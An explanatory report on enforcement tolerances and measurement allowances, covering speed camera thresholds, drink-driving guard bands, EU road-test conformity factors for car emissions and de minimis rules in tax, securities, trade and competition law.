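Hatton's main reason for national thresholds is fairness. Cameras detect most speeding offences and can't take a driver's circumstances into account, and inconsistent decisions may undermine public confidence in the police. This is a good argument for using the same threshold everywhere, but a threshold of 33 mph in every 30 mph zone would be as consistent as one of 35 mph. Hatton also wants to allow "some deviance from the posted limit", but does not explain why it should be 3 mph in one zone and 6 mph in another.

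Another common reason is that drivers rely on speedometers, which are less accurate than police equipment. But speedometers usually show more than the true speed, so drivers who trust them are less likely to break the limit. The European rule that Traxler and colleagues cite allows a speedometer to show up to 13 percent more than the true speed, so a driver who sees 130 km/h may be doing only 115. Speedometer error is a stronger argument for a tolerance when cars are old or altered. A commenter on *Speed, crashes, and tolerances* (2014), a blog post by the New Zealand statistician Lumley, noted that many cars in New Zealand were decades old and that changing the wheel size makes a speedometer inaccurate.

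The last reason is limited capacity, since every ticket costs money to issue and enforce. Traxler and colleagues attribute the German police's high threshold to this cost, given that the fine for exceeding the limit by up to 10 km/h was only €10. But the number of extra tickets from a lower threshold depends on how many drivers slow down in response.

### Breath and blood alcohol

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, or 80 milligrams per 100 milliliters of blood, according to Dorset Police. The Home Office (1983) announced in a circular that the police would not proceed against anyone with a breath result below 40 micrograms. This guard band of 5 micrograms, or 14 percent of the limit, was meant to ensure that everyone prosecuted had actually exceeded the limit, since a machine could read somewhat high and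 still be within its permitted range.

For blood tests, laboratories subtract the margin before they report the result. In Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament, a minister explained that laboratories averaged several analyses and subtracted 6 milligrams if the average was 100 or less, or 6 percent if it was higher. Laboratories would report an average of 90 to the court as "not less than" 84. The court received a cautious lower bound instead of a measured value with a separate statement of its uncertainty. Motor Offence, a law firm's website, describes a 6 percent deduction as current practice.

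The minister said that the deduction was at least three times the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The standard uncertainty near the limit was therefore about 2 milligrams at most. If errors follow a bell curve, a driver at exactly 80 milligrams would have about a 1 in 740 chance of being reported as over the limit. This is far stricter than the 1 in 20 that anti-doping laboratories aim for, although a drink-driving conviction is a criminal matter.

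The breath allowance is proportionally larger than the blood allowance, although the Home Office called them comparable. A blood average has to exceed 86 milligrams, which is 7.5 percent above the limit. If the two legal limits represent the same degree of intoxication, the breath threshold of 40 micrograms corresponds to about 91 milligrams in blood.

Delays in testing can widen the margin further. Denney, a chemist at the University of Greenwich, calculated that the British limit was in practice about 20 milligrams above the legal one. The law at the time let drivers with a breath result between 40 and 50 ask for a blood or urine test instead, and their alcohol level could fall while they waited. The delay had the same effect as an additional tolerance, although neither the guard band for breath nor the deduction for blood was meant to excuse these drivers.

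Scotland reduced its drink-drive limits to 22 micrograms in breath and 50 milligrams in blood in December 2014. On the same day, prosecutors narrowed their margin for borderline cases, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* (2014). A fixed margin is more generous when the limit is lower. For example, 5 micrograms is 14 percent of a limit of 35 but 23 percent of a limit of 22. If prosecutors had kept such a margin, drivers would have felt less of the reduction than Parliament intended.

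### What happened when police lowered the tolerance

The clearest evidence comes from Finland, where in September 2007 police lowered the threshold of the speed cameras on a rural road from 20 km/h above the limit to 4 km/h above it, and told the public. *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety* (Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, 2012) compared speeds there before and after the change with speeds on a control road. The average speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points.

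*What can Estonia learn from the Finnish Experience* (Kallberg, 2010) describes the same trial in more detail. The road was 43 kilometers long, and its 13 camera stations had been there since 2003, so the drop in speed did not come from installing cameras. The share of drivers over the limit fell by half. Speeds also fell by more than 3 km/h over a stretch of 6.5 kilometers, so drivers were not simply braking at the cameras. The police processed no more offences than before, even though they were acting on much smaller ones. The effect of the lower threshold can't be separated from that of the publicity, and these results concern speeds, not crashes.

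Police across New Zealand had been lowering their speed enforcement threshold from 10 km/h above the limit to 4 on holiday weekends since 2010, and in the summer of 2013–14 they did so for two full months. *The impacts of a reduced speed enforcement tolerance threshold on road safety* (2014) estimated from mobile camera readings that speeding by up to 10 km/h fell by 36 percent and speeding by more than that fell by 45 percent. The larger drop was among drivers who were already liable to a ticket under the old threshold. But NZ Police's *Evaluation of the 2013/14 Safer Summer Road Safety Campaign* notes that officers also increased visible enforcement during the campaign, which may explain part of both reductions.

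The effect on crashes is much less certain. Fatal crashes fell by 22 percent and serious ones by 8 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Lumley thought these reductions were too large for the campaign to have caused. Driving too fast for the conditions had contributed to about 30 percent of fatal crashes, so preventing 45 percent of those and no others would have reduced fatal crashes by about 14 percent. Lumley also found that crashes in which speed was a factor had been declining for years, and that the decline was no faster during the campaign than before it, or than in the neighboring months of November and February.

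In Victoria, Australia, authorities lowered the threshold as part of a package between 2000 and 2002. They also hid more of their mobile cameras, ran them for 50 percent more hours, reduced the standard urban speed limit, changed the penalties and advertised heavily. D'Elia, Newstead and Cameron (2007), in *Overall impact during 2001-2004 of Victorian speed-related package*, estimated that the package reduced crashes with casualties by 3.8 percent over the whole period and by 10 percent in the second half of 2004. Their model adjusted for other safety programs and economic conditions, but the results don't show how much the lower threshold contributed.

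Victoria's experience also shows a risk of narrow tolerances. GoAuto (2003), a motoring publication, reported that the state had cut its tolerance from 10 percent to 3 km/h. Police then found that several fixed cameras were defective, and the head of the state's Law Institute urged drivers who had paid fines from fixed cameras to seek refunds. If a faulty camera read 6 km/h too high on a road with a limit of 100, a driver travelling at 100 would get a ticket under the new tolerance but not under the old one. The old margin had protected drivers from some equipment faults, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. An authority that narrows such a margin therefore needs better checks on its instruments.

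### Whether drivers aim for the tolerance

Some drivers who know where penalties begin may drive just below that point. Traxler and colleagues looked for this behavior in about 155,000 speeding tickets from the Autobahn. German penalties rise in steps, for example at 20, 25 and 30 km/h above the limit. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of tickets at each speed and checked for "bunching", meaning more drivers just below a step than the curve predicted.

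They found 36 percent more tickets than expected just below the step at 25 km/h over the limit and 42 percent more below the step at 30, but no bunching at the steps from 40 km/h upward. The cluster below the 25 km/h step was at camera readings of 128 and 129, which become 124 and 125 after the 3 percent deduction. At least some drivers seem to have allowed for the deduction and used the guard band to drive faster, though inaccurate speedometers make it hard to know what speed they were aiming for.

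A survey of about 1,000 people supports this interpretation. Nearly all had heard of the deduction, and about a third of those could state it correctly. Among respondents who admitted to speeding, 85 percent said they would stay slightly below one of the steps. Drivers bunched much less than these answers suggest. A separate set of 290,000 readings from single-lane roads, which included drivers who complied, showed some bunching at the step for 15 km/h over the limit but none at the limit itself.

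Drivers also responded to the size of the penalty. In February 2009, Germany raised the fines for exceeding a limit by more than 20 km/h. The share of all measured vehicles that police ticketed for speeding by that much fell from 3.0 to 2.3 percent. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed, but the result held when the researchers matched the measurement sessions for time, weather and road conditions.

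Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied a threshold that was secret, unlike the steps in the German penalty scale. In Říčany, a town near Prague, cameras issued tickets only to cars at least 14 km/h over the limit. The researchers followed more than a million cars and compared those just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups had driven almost identically, but only the cars above the threshold had received tickets.

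After a ticket, the share of trips above the speed limit fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70 percent. The effect lasted at least two years. Most of these drivers slowed to slightly below the legal limit, rather than to just below the speed that triggered a ticket. They had learned that the town enforced its limit, but not how much speeding it tolerated. Repeat offenders, however, slowed down only a little after the first ticket and further after the second, which suggests that they were adjusting to the ticketing threshold more precisely.

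### Publishing or hiding the tolerance

Dušek and Traxler conclude that keeping a threshold secret can be good policy, because drivers who don't know it slow down more. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had provided a framework for this argument in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He distinguished conduct rules, which set out how the public should behave, from decision rules (a broader term here than in metrology), which set out how officials should treat people who break conduct rules. He imagined a society with "acoustic separation", in which each group hears only the rules addressed to it. Lawmakers there could tell drivers that the limit is 30 and tell officers to ignore readings below 35. Officers could then be lenient without giving drivers a reason to treat 34 as permitted.

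In practice, drivers often know the rules meant for officials. Britain publishes its enforcement thresholds to be transparent. Hatton admits that this has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers understand that they are unlikely to face action below 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Publishing the thresholds makes enforcement predictable but also weakens the posted limit.

New Zealand, by contrast, has become less open about its tolerances. Its police used to announce them, and in late 2014 they announced that the summer campaign would have none (Greater Auckland, *Speed tolerance gone*, 2014). In 2021 they removed the guidance on thresholds from their internal policy, partly because they thought it had confused the public. The transport agency, NZTA, has since taken over the cameras. When a member of the public asked in 2026 what tolerance the cameras used, NZTA (2026) refused to say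 even whether one existed, saying that disclosure would be likely to hinder law enforcement.

One objection to secrecy is that an authority can change a secret tolerance without warning. RNZ's *Police reduce threshold for speed cameras* (2022) reported that New Zealand's police had quietly moved the cameras' settings closer to the limit. Tickets for speeding by up to about 10 km/h rose from just under 20,000 in January 2021 to more than 90,000 in January 2022. One driver, caught at 47 km/h in a 40 km/h zone, cited an old police manual that advised leeway up to 10 km/h. The police replied that this had not been their advice for years.

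A lower threshold that nobody knows about can slow drivers down only after the tickets arrive. In the Finnish trial, where police publicized a much larger reduction, the number of offences they had to process did not rise, though the two cases differ in too many ways to prove that publicity made the difference. Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that the driver knew the limit was 40 and had no right to break it, but this doesn't address the practical effects of secrecy.

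The threshold is also hard to keep secret from people who have a strong reason to discover it. New Zealand's police found that some motorists had inferred an informal tolerance from the settings at which cameras took pictures. In Říčany, most drivers had little chance to learn the threshold, because they received few tickets and each ticket revealed only that one speed was above it. A small group of AI developers who deal repeatedly with the same regulator and employ lawyers to study its decisions would probably learn a hidden tolerance much faster.

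The case for secrecy also applies only to the part of the margin that excuses real violations. A driver who complied with the limit needs to know the camera's accuracy and the police's allowance for error to contest a false reading. An authority could publish its deduction for measurement error and keep any further tolerance secret. Some drivers would exploit the published deduction, as the German tickets suggest, but at 100 km/h a 3 percent deduction gives them only about 3 km/h. The British thresholds, which combine both margins in one published number, give drivers on a 70 mph road up to 9 mph.

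## Measurement allowances in vehicle emissions tests

When the European Union began testing cars' emissions on the road in 2017, it let them emit more than double the legal limit. As with the British speeding thresholds, one published number combined an allowance for measurement error with a tolerance for real breaches. But EU law required a yearly review of the number, and three cities went to court over who had the right to set it.

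Since September 2014, the Euro 6 standard has limited new types of diesel car to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometer. These exhaust gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. A car maker must show in approval tests that a model meets the limit before it goes on sale. Until 2017, the only such test took place in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers.

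Cars that passed the laboratory test emitted far more on the road. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) puts the emissions of the first Euro 6 diesels at three to seven times the limit. The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* gives a higher average, 700 to 800 mg/km. The laboratory test did not represent normal driving well, and some makers had also installed "defeat devices", which weakened the emission controls outside test conditions. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using one.

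### Why road tests are less exact

For a road test, technicians fit the car with a portable emissions measurement system, which includes a gas analyzer, a flow meter for the exhaust and a satellite positioning receiver. Every second, the equipment records the concentration of NOx in the exhaust, c, and the mass of exhaust flowing out, q. Over a trip of d kilometers, the result is

E = k × (c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃q₃ + …) / d

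where k is a constant that converts concentration into mass.

A laboratory collects diluted exhaust in bags and measures the concentration once, just after calibrating the analyzer. On the road, the analyzer runs for up to two hours amid vibration and changes in temperature and air pressure, and its zero point can drift. If the zero point rises by 5 at the start of the trip, every later reading will be 5 parts per million too high. The resulting error in milligrams is larger for big engines because they produce more exhaust.

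Giechaskiel and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calculated that the portable equipment added uncertainty of about 10 percent from the flow meter, 5 percent from the analyzer and 4 percent from the distance measurement. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, or about 12 percent. They added 3 percent for imperfect timing between the instruments and subtracted 3 percent for the laboratory's own uncertainty, since the allowance was meant to cover only the uncertainty the road test added. At the limit of 80 mg/km, the resulting 12 percent is about 10 mg/km.

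If the zero point drifted gradually to the permitted maximum of 5 parts per million, it would add up to 10 mg/km, but a jump to that maximum at the start could add 25 mg/km in the worst cases. The total was therefore 24 percent of the limit with gradual drift and 43 percent with an initial jump.

Both totals favored the car maker. Giechaskiel and colleagues considered only upward drift, used the maximum the rules permitted, and added it in full. In 384 tests, the average drift was less than a tenth of that maximum. Calibration checks found flow meter errors below 4 percent except at very low flows, but they kept a 10 percent allowance because meters on the market differed and were hard to check in practice. They wanted no car to fail because of the equipment, so their approach is guarded rejection with a wide guard band.

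A percentage calculated at 80 mg/km is also wrong for other limits, because drift adds a roughly fixed number of milligrams. The same method gives an extra uncertainty of 29 to 54 percent at 60 mg/km, the limit for gasoline cars, but only 14 to 17 percent at 500 mg/km.

### How 80 became 168

The EU set the limit for road tests by multiplying the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". A committee of national experts agreed on the factors in October 2015, and the Commission adopted them in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016). The first factor was 2.1, which raised the limit from 80 to 168 mg/km. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. A factor of 1.5, giving a limit of 120 mg/km, was to replace it for new models in January 2020 and for all new cars a year later.

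Instrument error accounts for only a small part of the first factor. The JRC's *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* (2015), presented four weeks before the committee's vote, put the added uncertainty of the portable equipment at no more than 30 percent. About 7 points came from the basic accuracy of the instruments, up to 3 from timing and up to 20 from drift. The committee raised the first factor from 1.6, the figure in the Commission's draft, *Commission Regulation (EU) …/…* (2015). It also raised the second, for which the Commission had proposed 1.2, according to DieselNet's *EU court rejects "excessively high" RDE NOx limits* (2018).

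The difference between 168 and 80 is 88 mg/km, which can be divided as follows.

| Part of the allowance | mg/km | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument error, at the JRC's upper estimate of 30 percent | 24 | 27% |
| Additional caution about the instruments, from 30 to 50 percent | 16 | 18% |
| Temporary extra, from a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 | 48 | 55% |

A technical argument for the additional caution was that the 2015 estimate was based on four vehicles with engines of 1.2 to 3.0 liters and assumed that drift built up gradually. Giechaskiel and colleagues point out that the error could be larger for bigger engines or if the drift came early in the trip.

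The largest part of the allowance, 48 mg/km, gave the industry time to comply. The 2016 regulation introduced the requirements in two steps so that manufacturers could "gradually adapt", and only the second step required them to comply fully with the limit plus a margin for the measuring equipment. In 2019 the European Commission described the first factor differently, as covering the "statistical uncertainty of the test procedure" as well as the equipment. Results vary between trips with traffic, weather and route, but the Joint Research Centre had noted that this variation could also justify a lower factor, because a car with high emissions might pass on an easy trip.

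If the portable equipment added an error of at most 25 mg/km, as the JRC estimated, a car that read 168 mg/km on the road test was emitting at least about 143 mg/km, so it passed while clearly exceeding the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. Even so, the industry had a reasonable case for more time, because carmakers had to improve the catalysts that remove NOx, and add them to models that had none, to pass at 168. DieselNet argues that 168 on the road was in practice a much stricter target than 80 in the laboratory. But how long to give the industry is a policy decision that studies of the instruments cannot settle.

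### The challenge by Paris, Brussels and Madrid

The European Parliament and the Council had enacted the limit of 80 and given the Commission power to set test procedures and amend "non-essential" parts of the law. Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, argued that the Commission had used this power to weaken the limit itself.

The General Court of the European Union agreed with the cities in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). It held that the limit was an essential element of the law and that cars had to meet it in real driving, so the Commission could not raise it by applying correction coefficients. The court added that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but that this one was so large that it was impossible to know whether a car met the standard. The ruling left open whether a smaller coefficient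 that covered only instrument error would have been lawful.

The court annulled the factors but left the rest of the road test in place. To avoid a legal gap, it kept the factors in force for up to 12 months after the appeal deadline or, if there was an appeal, after its dismissal. Germany, Hungary and the Commission all appealed.

The Commission's main defense was that it had not changed the limit. It argued that every car still had to meet 80 mg/km in the laboratory, so adding a road test could only make approval harder. Advocate General Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeals, accepted much of this account in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, and agreed that the new test had probably improved compliance. But he reasoned that the new rule should be compared with what the law had required all along, which was 80 mg/km in real driving, and the new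 rule expressly allowed more than that.

Bobek regarded conformity factors as technical details in principle, but a lenient enough test changes the limit in practice, even if the legal text stays the same. The General Court had to decide, as a question of fact, whether these factors changed the limit, and Bobek saw no sign that it had distorted the evidence. He therefore recommended rejecting the appeals.

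The deciding question was instead whether the cities had the right to sue. The General Court had ruled that they did, because an EU directive prevented them from banning cars that had passed the approval tests. Bobek thought that this misread the directive, but he still considered the cities directly affected, because they would need harsher traffic measures to meet their own legal duties on air quality if the EU tolerated dirtier cars. He admitted that it was "a close call". He also warned that the Commission often negotiates technical rules with industry, and that if only industry can challenge those rules, the Commission's safest course is to write ones that industry likes.

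In January 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment and dismissed the cities' case as inadmissible (*The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It held that the regulation did not directly affect the cities' legal position, because the directive governed the approval and sale of vehicles, not their later use, and so left cities free to restrict traffic. The court did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors. The General Court's judgment no longer has legal force, but the Court of Justice did not reject its reasoning about the limit.

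While the appeals were pending, the European Commission had asked the European Parliament and the Council to enact the factors themselves and to let it lower them each year. This would have met the General Court's objection. But Parliament wanted to cut the factor to 1.32 at once and abolish it by 30 September 2022. The Council refused to phase it out without evidence that the equipment had improved enough, and they were still deadlocked in April 2021, according to DieselNet's overview of road testing. The Council had warned that the factors would lapse if the General Court's ruling survived. The 2022 judgment removed that risk, and the next reduction again came through the committee of national experts.

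### How the factor fell to 1.10

The table gives each value with the road limit it implies for a diesel car. The two JRC figures were findings about the equipment and did not change the law.

| Date | Event | Factor | Limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Temporary factor takes effect for new models | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | Final factor takes effect for new models, after a cut from the planned 1.5 in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 |
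| February 2020 | JRC review | 1.32 | 106 |
| February 2021 | JRC review | 1.23 | 98 |
| September 2023 | Euro 6e standard takes effect for new models | 1.10 | 88 |

The first cut followed a change in the equipment rules. Analyzers measure two nitrogen oxides separately, and the original rules allowed each measurement to drift by 5 parts per million, or 10 in total. With equipment manufacturers' support, the Commission halved the total to 5. The JRC's next review produced the figures of 24 and 43 percent described above, and the EU adopted the higher one.

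For the 2020 review, the JRC measured drift in real use on equipment from four manufacturers, according to DieselNet's *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2020). Pubaffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* reports that the 2021 review drew on more than 550 tests. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) attributes the lower figure to two changes. The uncertainty of flow meters in urban driving fell from 10 to 7.5 percent, and the JRC began to treat drift as random instead of assuming that it always raised the result.

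The JRC also found that the margin would fall to 10 percent if the rules reduced the permitted drift from 5 to 3 parts per million and took account of the drift observed in each test. More than 94 percent of tests already met the stricter figure. Much of the reduction therefore came from better statistics and tighter specifications, as well as better instruments. When an allowance covers the worst equipment that the rules permit, a regulator can reduce the allowance by banning that equipment.

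But the factor of 1.43 remained in force for three and a half years after the JRC had found 1.32 sufficient, because a review did not change the factor until the Commission and the national experts acted on it. They did so in August 2022, when they approved Euro 6e. DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* notes that the new rules also renamed the conformity factor an "error margin", which describes the remaining allowance more accurately. The margin of 10 percent has applied to all new cars since September 2024, according to the UK government's *EM on an EU regulation to introduce Euro 6e emissions requirements* (2023).

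The next standard, Euro 7, has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars a year later. The Commission's proposal stated that road tests no longer needed conformity factors, because the limits would be based on road measurements. Parltrack (2023) records an amendment to delete that statement. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), requires the Commission to follow the existing measurement methods.

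The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) requires the final result of a road test not to exceed the Euro 7 limit itself. However, the tests follow a United Nations regulation that contains the same margins as Euro 6e, according to DieselNet's overview. The 10 percent margin therefore appears to remain as a correction to the result, much as German police deduct 3 percent from a speed camera reading, rather than as a multiple of the limit.

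### The American allowance for truck engines

The United States had faced the same problem more than ten years earlier, when it began using portable equipment to check truck engines on the road. Regulators and engine makers worked out the allowance through a joint test program, which Giechaskiel and colleagues describe. The program first measured each source of error in controlled laboratory experiments by comparing the portable equipment with reference instruments. Each set of results gave an "error surface" showing how far the portable reading differed from the reference reading under different conditions.

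The next step was a Monte Carlo simulation. For a given level of emissions, a computer picked a random error from each source, combined the errors and recorded the total, repeating this many times. The spread of the totals showed how far a road reading was likely to differ from a laboratory one. Regulators added the resulting allowance to the limit, whereas the EU multiplied the limit by a factor.

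The simulation has an advantage over the EU's early method, in which Giechaskiel and colleagues added the worst permitted drift to the other errors, as if all the errors could occur in the same direction at once. The simulation draws errors at random, so it weights such coincidences by how likely they are. The results are still hard to compare, because the American tests judged stretches of driving as short as 30 seconds, while the EU averages over the whole trip. A slight mismatch in timing between the flow meter and the analyzer can distort a 30-second result but has little effect on one that covers 90 minutes.

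For engines from 2007 to 2009, the NOx allowance was 600 milligrams per kilowatt-hour of engine work, or about 23 percent of the standard. For engines after 2010, it was 200 milligrams, or more than 60 percent of the standard. The allowance fell by two-thirds, while the standard, calculated from those percentages, fell by more than 85 percent.

### Whether car makers used the margin

European carmakers mostly stayed well below the raised limit. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars since 2015. Roughly 90 of them had gone through road testing for their approval, and all of those met the road-test limits, which include the conformity factor. Most of the older diesels emitted much more than their laboratory limits allowed, in some cases several grams per kilometer.

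Many cars didn't need the factor. The campaign group Transport & Environment analyzed 307 road-test results that carmakers had published for diesels approved under the new rules. Its *EU must withdraw carmakers' 'license to pollute'* reports that 87 percent were below 80 mg/km both in the urban part of the trip and overall, and that only eight exceeded 80 mg/km over the whole trip. The group concluded that the technology to meet the original limit already existed and that governments had turned a narrow allowance for measurement error into permission to pollute.

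Car makers warned that they might be unable to sell 7.5 million planned diesels without the factor. The warning served their interests, but it is compatible with the test results. A car must stay under the limit on every valid trip, so a maker needs some room between a typical result and the limit. A model that emits 60 mg/km on an ordinary trip might exceed the limit of 80 on a cold day with a heavy load. The published results also came from the makers themselves, and one good result does not show how a car performs on harder trips.

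A tolerance in an older European rule for carbon dioxide let carmakers declare an official figure for each model up to 4 percent below the measured one. A car that measured 125 grams per kilometer could have an official figure of 120. Random measurement errors largely cancel out across a maker's range because some are high and others low, but this tolerance could lower the figure for every model. If all makers used it in full, the average official figure would be 4 percent lower without any reduction in emissions.

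## De minimis rules for breaches too small to matter

A de minimis rule excuses a breach for being too small to matter, even if everyone agrees that it happened and knows its exact size. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Most of the margins described so far, by contrast, deal at least partly with doubt about a measurement.

Suppose two firms face a limit of 100. Firm A's perfect meter reads 101. Firm B's meter reads 110, with a standard uncertainty of 8. Under guarded rejection at the 5 percent level, A's guard band is zero, so A is in violation for an excess of 1 percent. B's guard band is 13.2, so B is not found in violation, although the chance that it exceeded the limit is about 89 percent. A de minimis rule that excuses breaches of up to 2 percent would excuse A. It would excuse B only if B's true excess was also within 2 percent, and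 the chance that B was above 102 is 84 percent. An authority that wanted to forgive small breaches and also allow for measurement uncertainty would add the two margins and act against B only if its reading exceeded 115.2.

### Small amounts in tax law

An American taxpayer who understates income tax owes the missing amount, however small. Under the U.S. Code's *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, the government adds a 20 percent penalty if the understatement is "substantial", which for an individual means more than 10 percent of the correct tax or $5,000, whichever is greater. For someone who owes $100,000, the threshold is $10,000. A taxpayer who reports $90,100 of that is $9,900 short and avoids this penalty, while one who reports $89,900 is $10,100 short and pays a further $2,020, because the 20 percent applies to the whole understatement.

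For ordinary corporations, the threshold is also 10 percent, but with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $10 million. A corporation that owes $1 billion therefore reaches it with an error of 1 percent, which is still a lot of money for the government to lose.

The threshold does not protect people who meant to underpay, because a 20 percent penalty also applies to underpayments of any size caused by negligence or by careless, reckless or intentional disregard of the rules. A large understatement can still escape the penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, according to the federal regulation in the eCFR. In effect, the size of the error decides the outcome only when there is no better evidence of how it happened.

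The statute allows much more room where taxpayers have to estimate. If they overvalue property, the misvaluation penalty begins only when the claimed value reaches 150 percent of the correct one. The owner of a painting worth $100,000 could claim a value of $149,000 without reaching that threshold. Appraisers often disagree about such values, so this margin covers measurement error as well as small breaches.

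The rule for bonds sold at a discount involves no measurement error. A company that sells a bond for $980 and repays $1,000 ten years later is in effect paying the buyer $20 in interest, which tax lawyers call original issue discount. Buyers normally have to report part of the discount as income every year. But according to the IRS's *Guide to Original Issue Discount (OID) Instruments* (2025), they can treat the discount as zero if it is less than 0.25 percent of the repayment, multiplied by the number of full years until the bond matures. The allowance here is 0.0025 × $1,000 × 10 = $25, so the buyer can ignore the $20. If the bond had cost $950, the buyer would have to report the whole $50 over the ten years, not only the $25 above the allowance.

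In this case the law disregards a small amount of income, and nobody has broken a rule. A company could easily set the price at $975.01 to stay inside the allowance, but the tax authority has little reason to object, because the buyer still pays tax on the discount. Under the IRS's *Definition of OID*, a Treasury regulation, the buyer counts the small discount as a gain when the company repays the principal. The government collects the tax later, and perhaps at a lower rate, while the buyer avoids ten years of entries of about $2 each.

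### Small errors in securities law

Companies that sell shares or bonds in the United States must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Regulation D exempts some private and smaller offers that meet a list of conditions. To prevent a single slip from destroying the exemption for a whole offer, the SEC added Rule 508, the SEC's *Insignificant deviations from a term, condition or requirement of Regulation D* (1989). A company that has failed to meet a condition keeps the exemption for its sale to a particular buyer if it shows that:

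- the condition was not directly intended to protect that buyer;
- the failure was insignificant to the offer as a whole;
- the company made a good-faith and reasonable attempt to meet all the conditions.

If a company forgets to give one buyer a required document, it may keep the exemption for its sales to everyone else, but it is unlikely to keep it for the sale to that buyer. Even if it keeps the exemption, the SEC can still take action over the failure.

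Rule 508 contains no percentage threshold, and it never excuses a breach of Regulation D's main numerical limits. CertFuel's *Insignificant Deviations From Regulation D* lists the failures that always count as significant: advertising to the general public, raising more than the maximum amount and selling to too many buyers. So a company can lose the exemption over a single extra buyer. It can avoid this harsh result because it can count its buyers and dollars exactly and stop in time.

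Accountants developed a looser rule. American accounting standards don't apply to "immaterial" items, and many companies and auditors assumed that an error below 5 percent was immaterial. In a speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that some companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling." DePree and Grant, writing for accountants in 2000, described the misuse of materiality as one of the most popular ways to manipulate reported earnings.

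The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), or SAB 99, which sets out the staff's views and is not a formal rule. Its main example is a company that overstates its earnings by 4 percent, or 2 cents a share, so the true figure must be 50 cents and the reported one 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the error would make the company appear to have beaten a forecast it had missed.

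The staff accept 5 percent only as a starting point. Legally, an error is material if a reasonable person would be substantially likely to consider it important. A small error may therefore be material if it hides a missed forecast, turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or earns its managers a bonus. Materiality also depends on how precisely an item can be measured. A company can add up its unpaid bills almost exactly but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost, so an error that is trivial in the estimate may be material in the bills.

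### Small margins in trade and competition law

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. A country whose industry suffers as a result can impose extra duties on the product. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* requires investigators to stop at once if the dumping margin is less than 2 percent of the export price. An exporter that charges $100 abroad and $101.90 at home therefore faces no such duties, even if it keeps those prices for years. The margin is an estimate, because investigators adjust the prices for differences in taxes, quantities and terms of sale, but they compare it with 2 percent without a guard band.

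Investigators also normally disregard a country that supplies less than 3 percent of the imports of a product, unless several such countries together supply more than 7 percent. Two countries supplying 2.9 percent each would be disregarded because their combined share is 5.8 percent, but three supplying 2.5 percent each would not, because their combined share is 7.5 percent.

Disregarding small margins can hurt other exporters. When there are too many exporters to examine, investigators take a sample, and the average margin in the sample usually caps the duty on exporters outside it. Investigators must leave margins below 2 percent out of that average. If the sample is two exporters of equal size with margins of 1 and 19 percent, the cap is 19 percent instead of 10.

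European competition law has de minimis thresholds that companies may temporarily exceed by a small amount. The law prohibits companies from making agreements that appreciably restrict competition. In a 2014 notice, the European Commission set the market shares up to which it considers the effect too small to count. Competitors may together have up to 10 percent of the market, and companies that don't compete with each other may have up to 15 percent each, according to the University of Bergen. Jones Day's *EU Commission Adopts Revised Safe Harbor Rules for Minor Agreements* (2014) adds that companies may exceed these thresholds by up to 2 percentage points for two years. Two competitors whose combined share rises from 9 to 11.5 percent would keep their protection for that time, but at 12.5 percent they would lose it. The allowance makes sense because a company's share can rise when a rival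 shrinks, without any change in the agreement.

The thresholds drop to 5 percent where many similar agreements together restrict a market. The Commission considers this combined effect unlikely if the agreements cover less than 30 percent of the market. A small market share never excuses agreements whose object is to restrict competition, such as price fixing.

### Intent, accumulation and good faith

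Three conditions recur in these rules, though not in all of them.

| Rule | Effect of intent | Small breaches that count together | Effect of trying to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax understatement | Intentional disregard draws a penalty at any size | All errors in one tax year | Reasonable cause and good faith can excuse a large error |
| Small bond discount | None | None | None |
| Rule 508 | A deliberate failure is not a good-faith attempt | Failures that are significant to the whole offer | The company must show a good-faith and reasonable attempt |
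| SAB 99 | A deliberate error can be unlawful even if immaterial | Errors within a year and across years | Companies need not always correct ordinary slips |
| Dumping | None | Imports from small suppliers, above 7 percent | None |
| EU competition notice | No protection for agreements whose object is to restrict competition | Parallel agreements, which lower the threshold to 5 percent | No fine for an honest mistake about market share |

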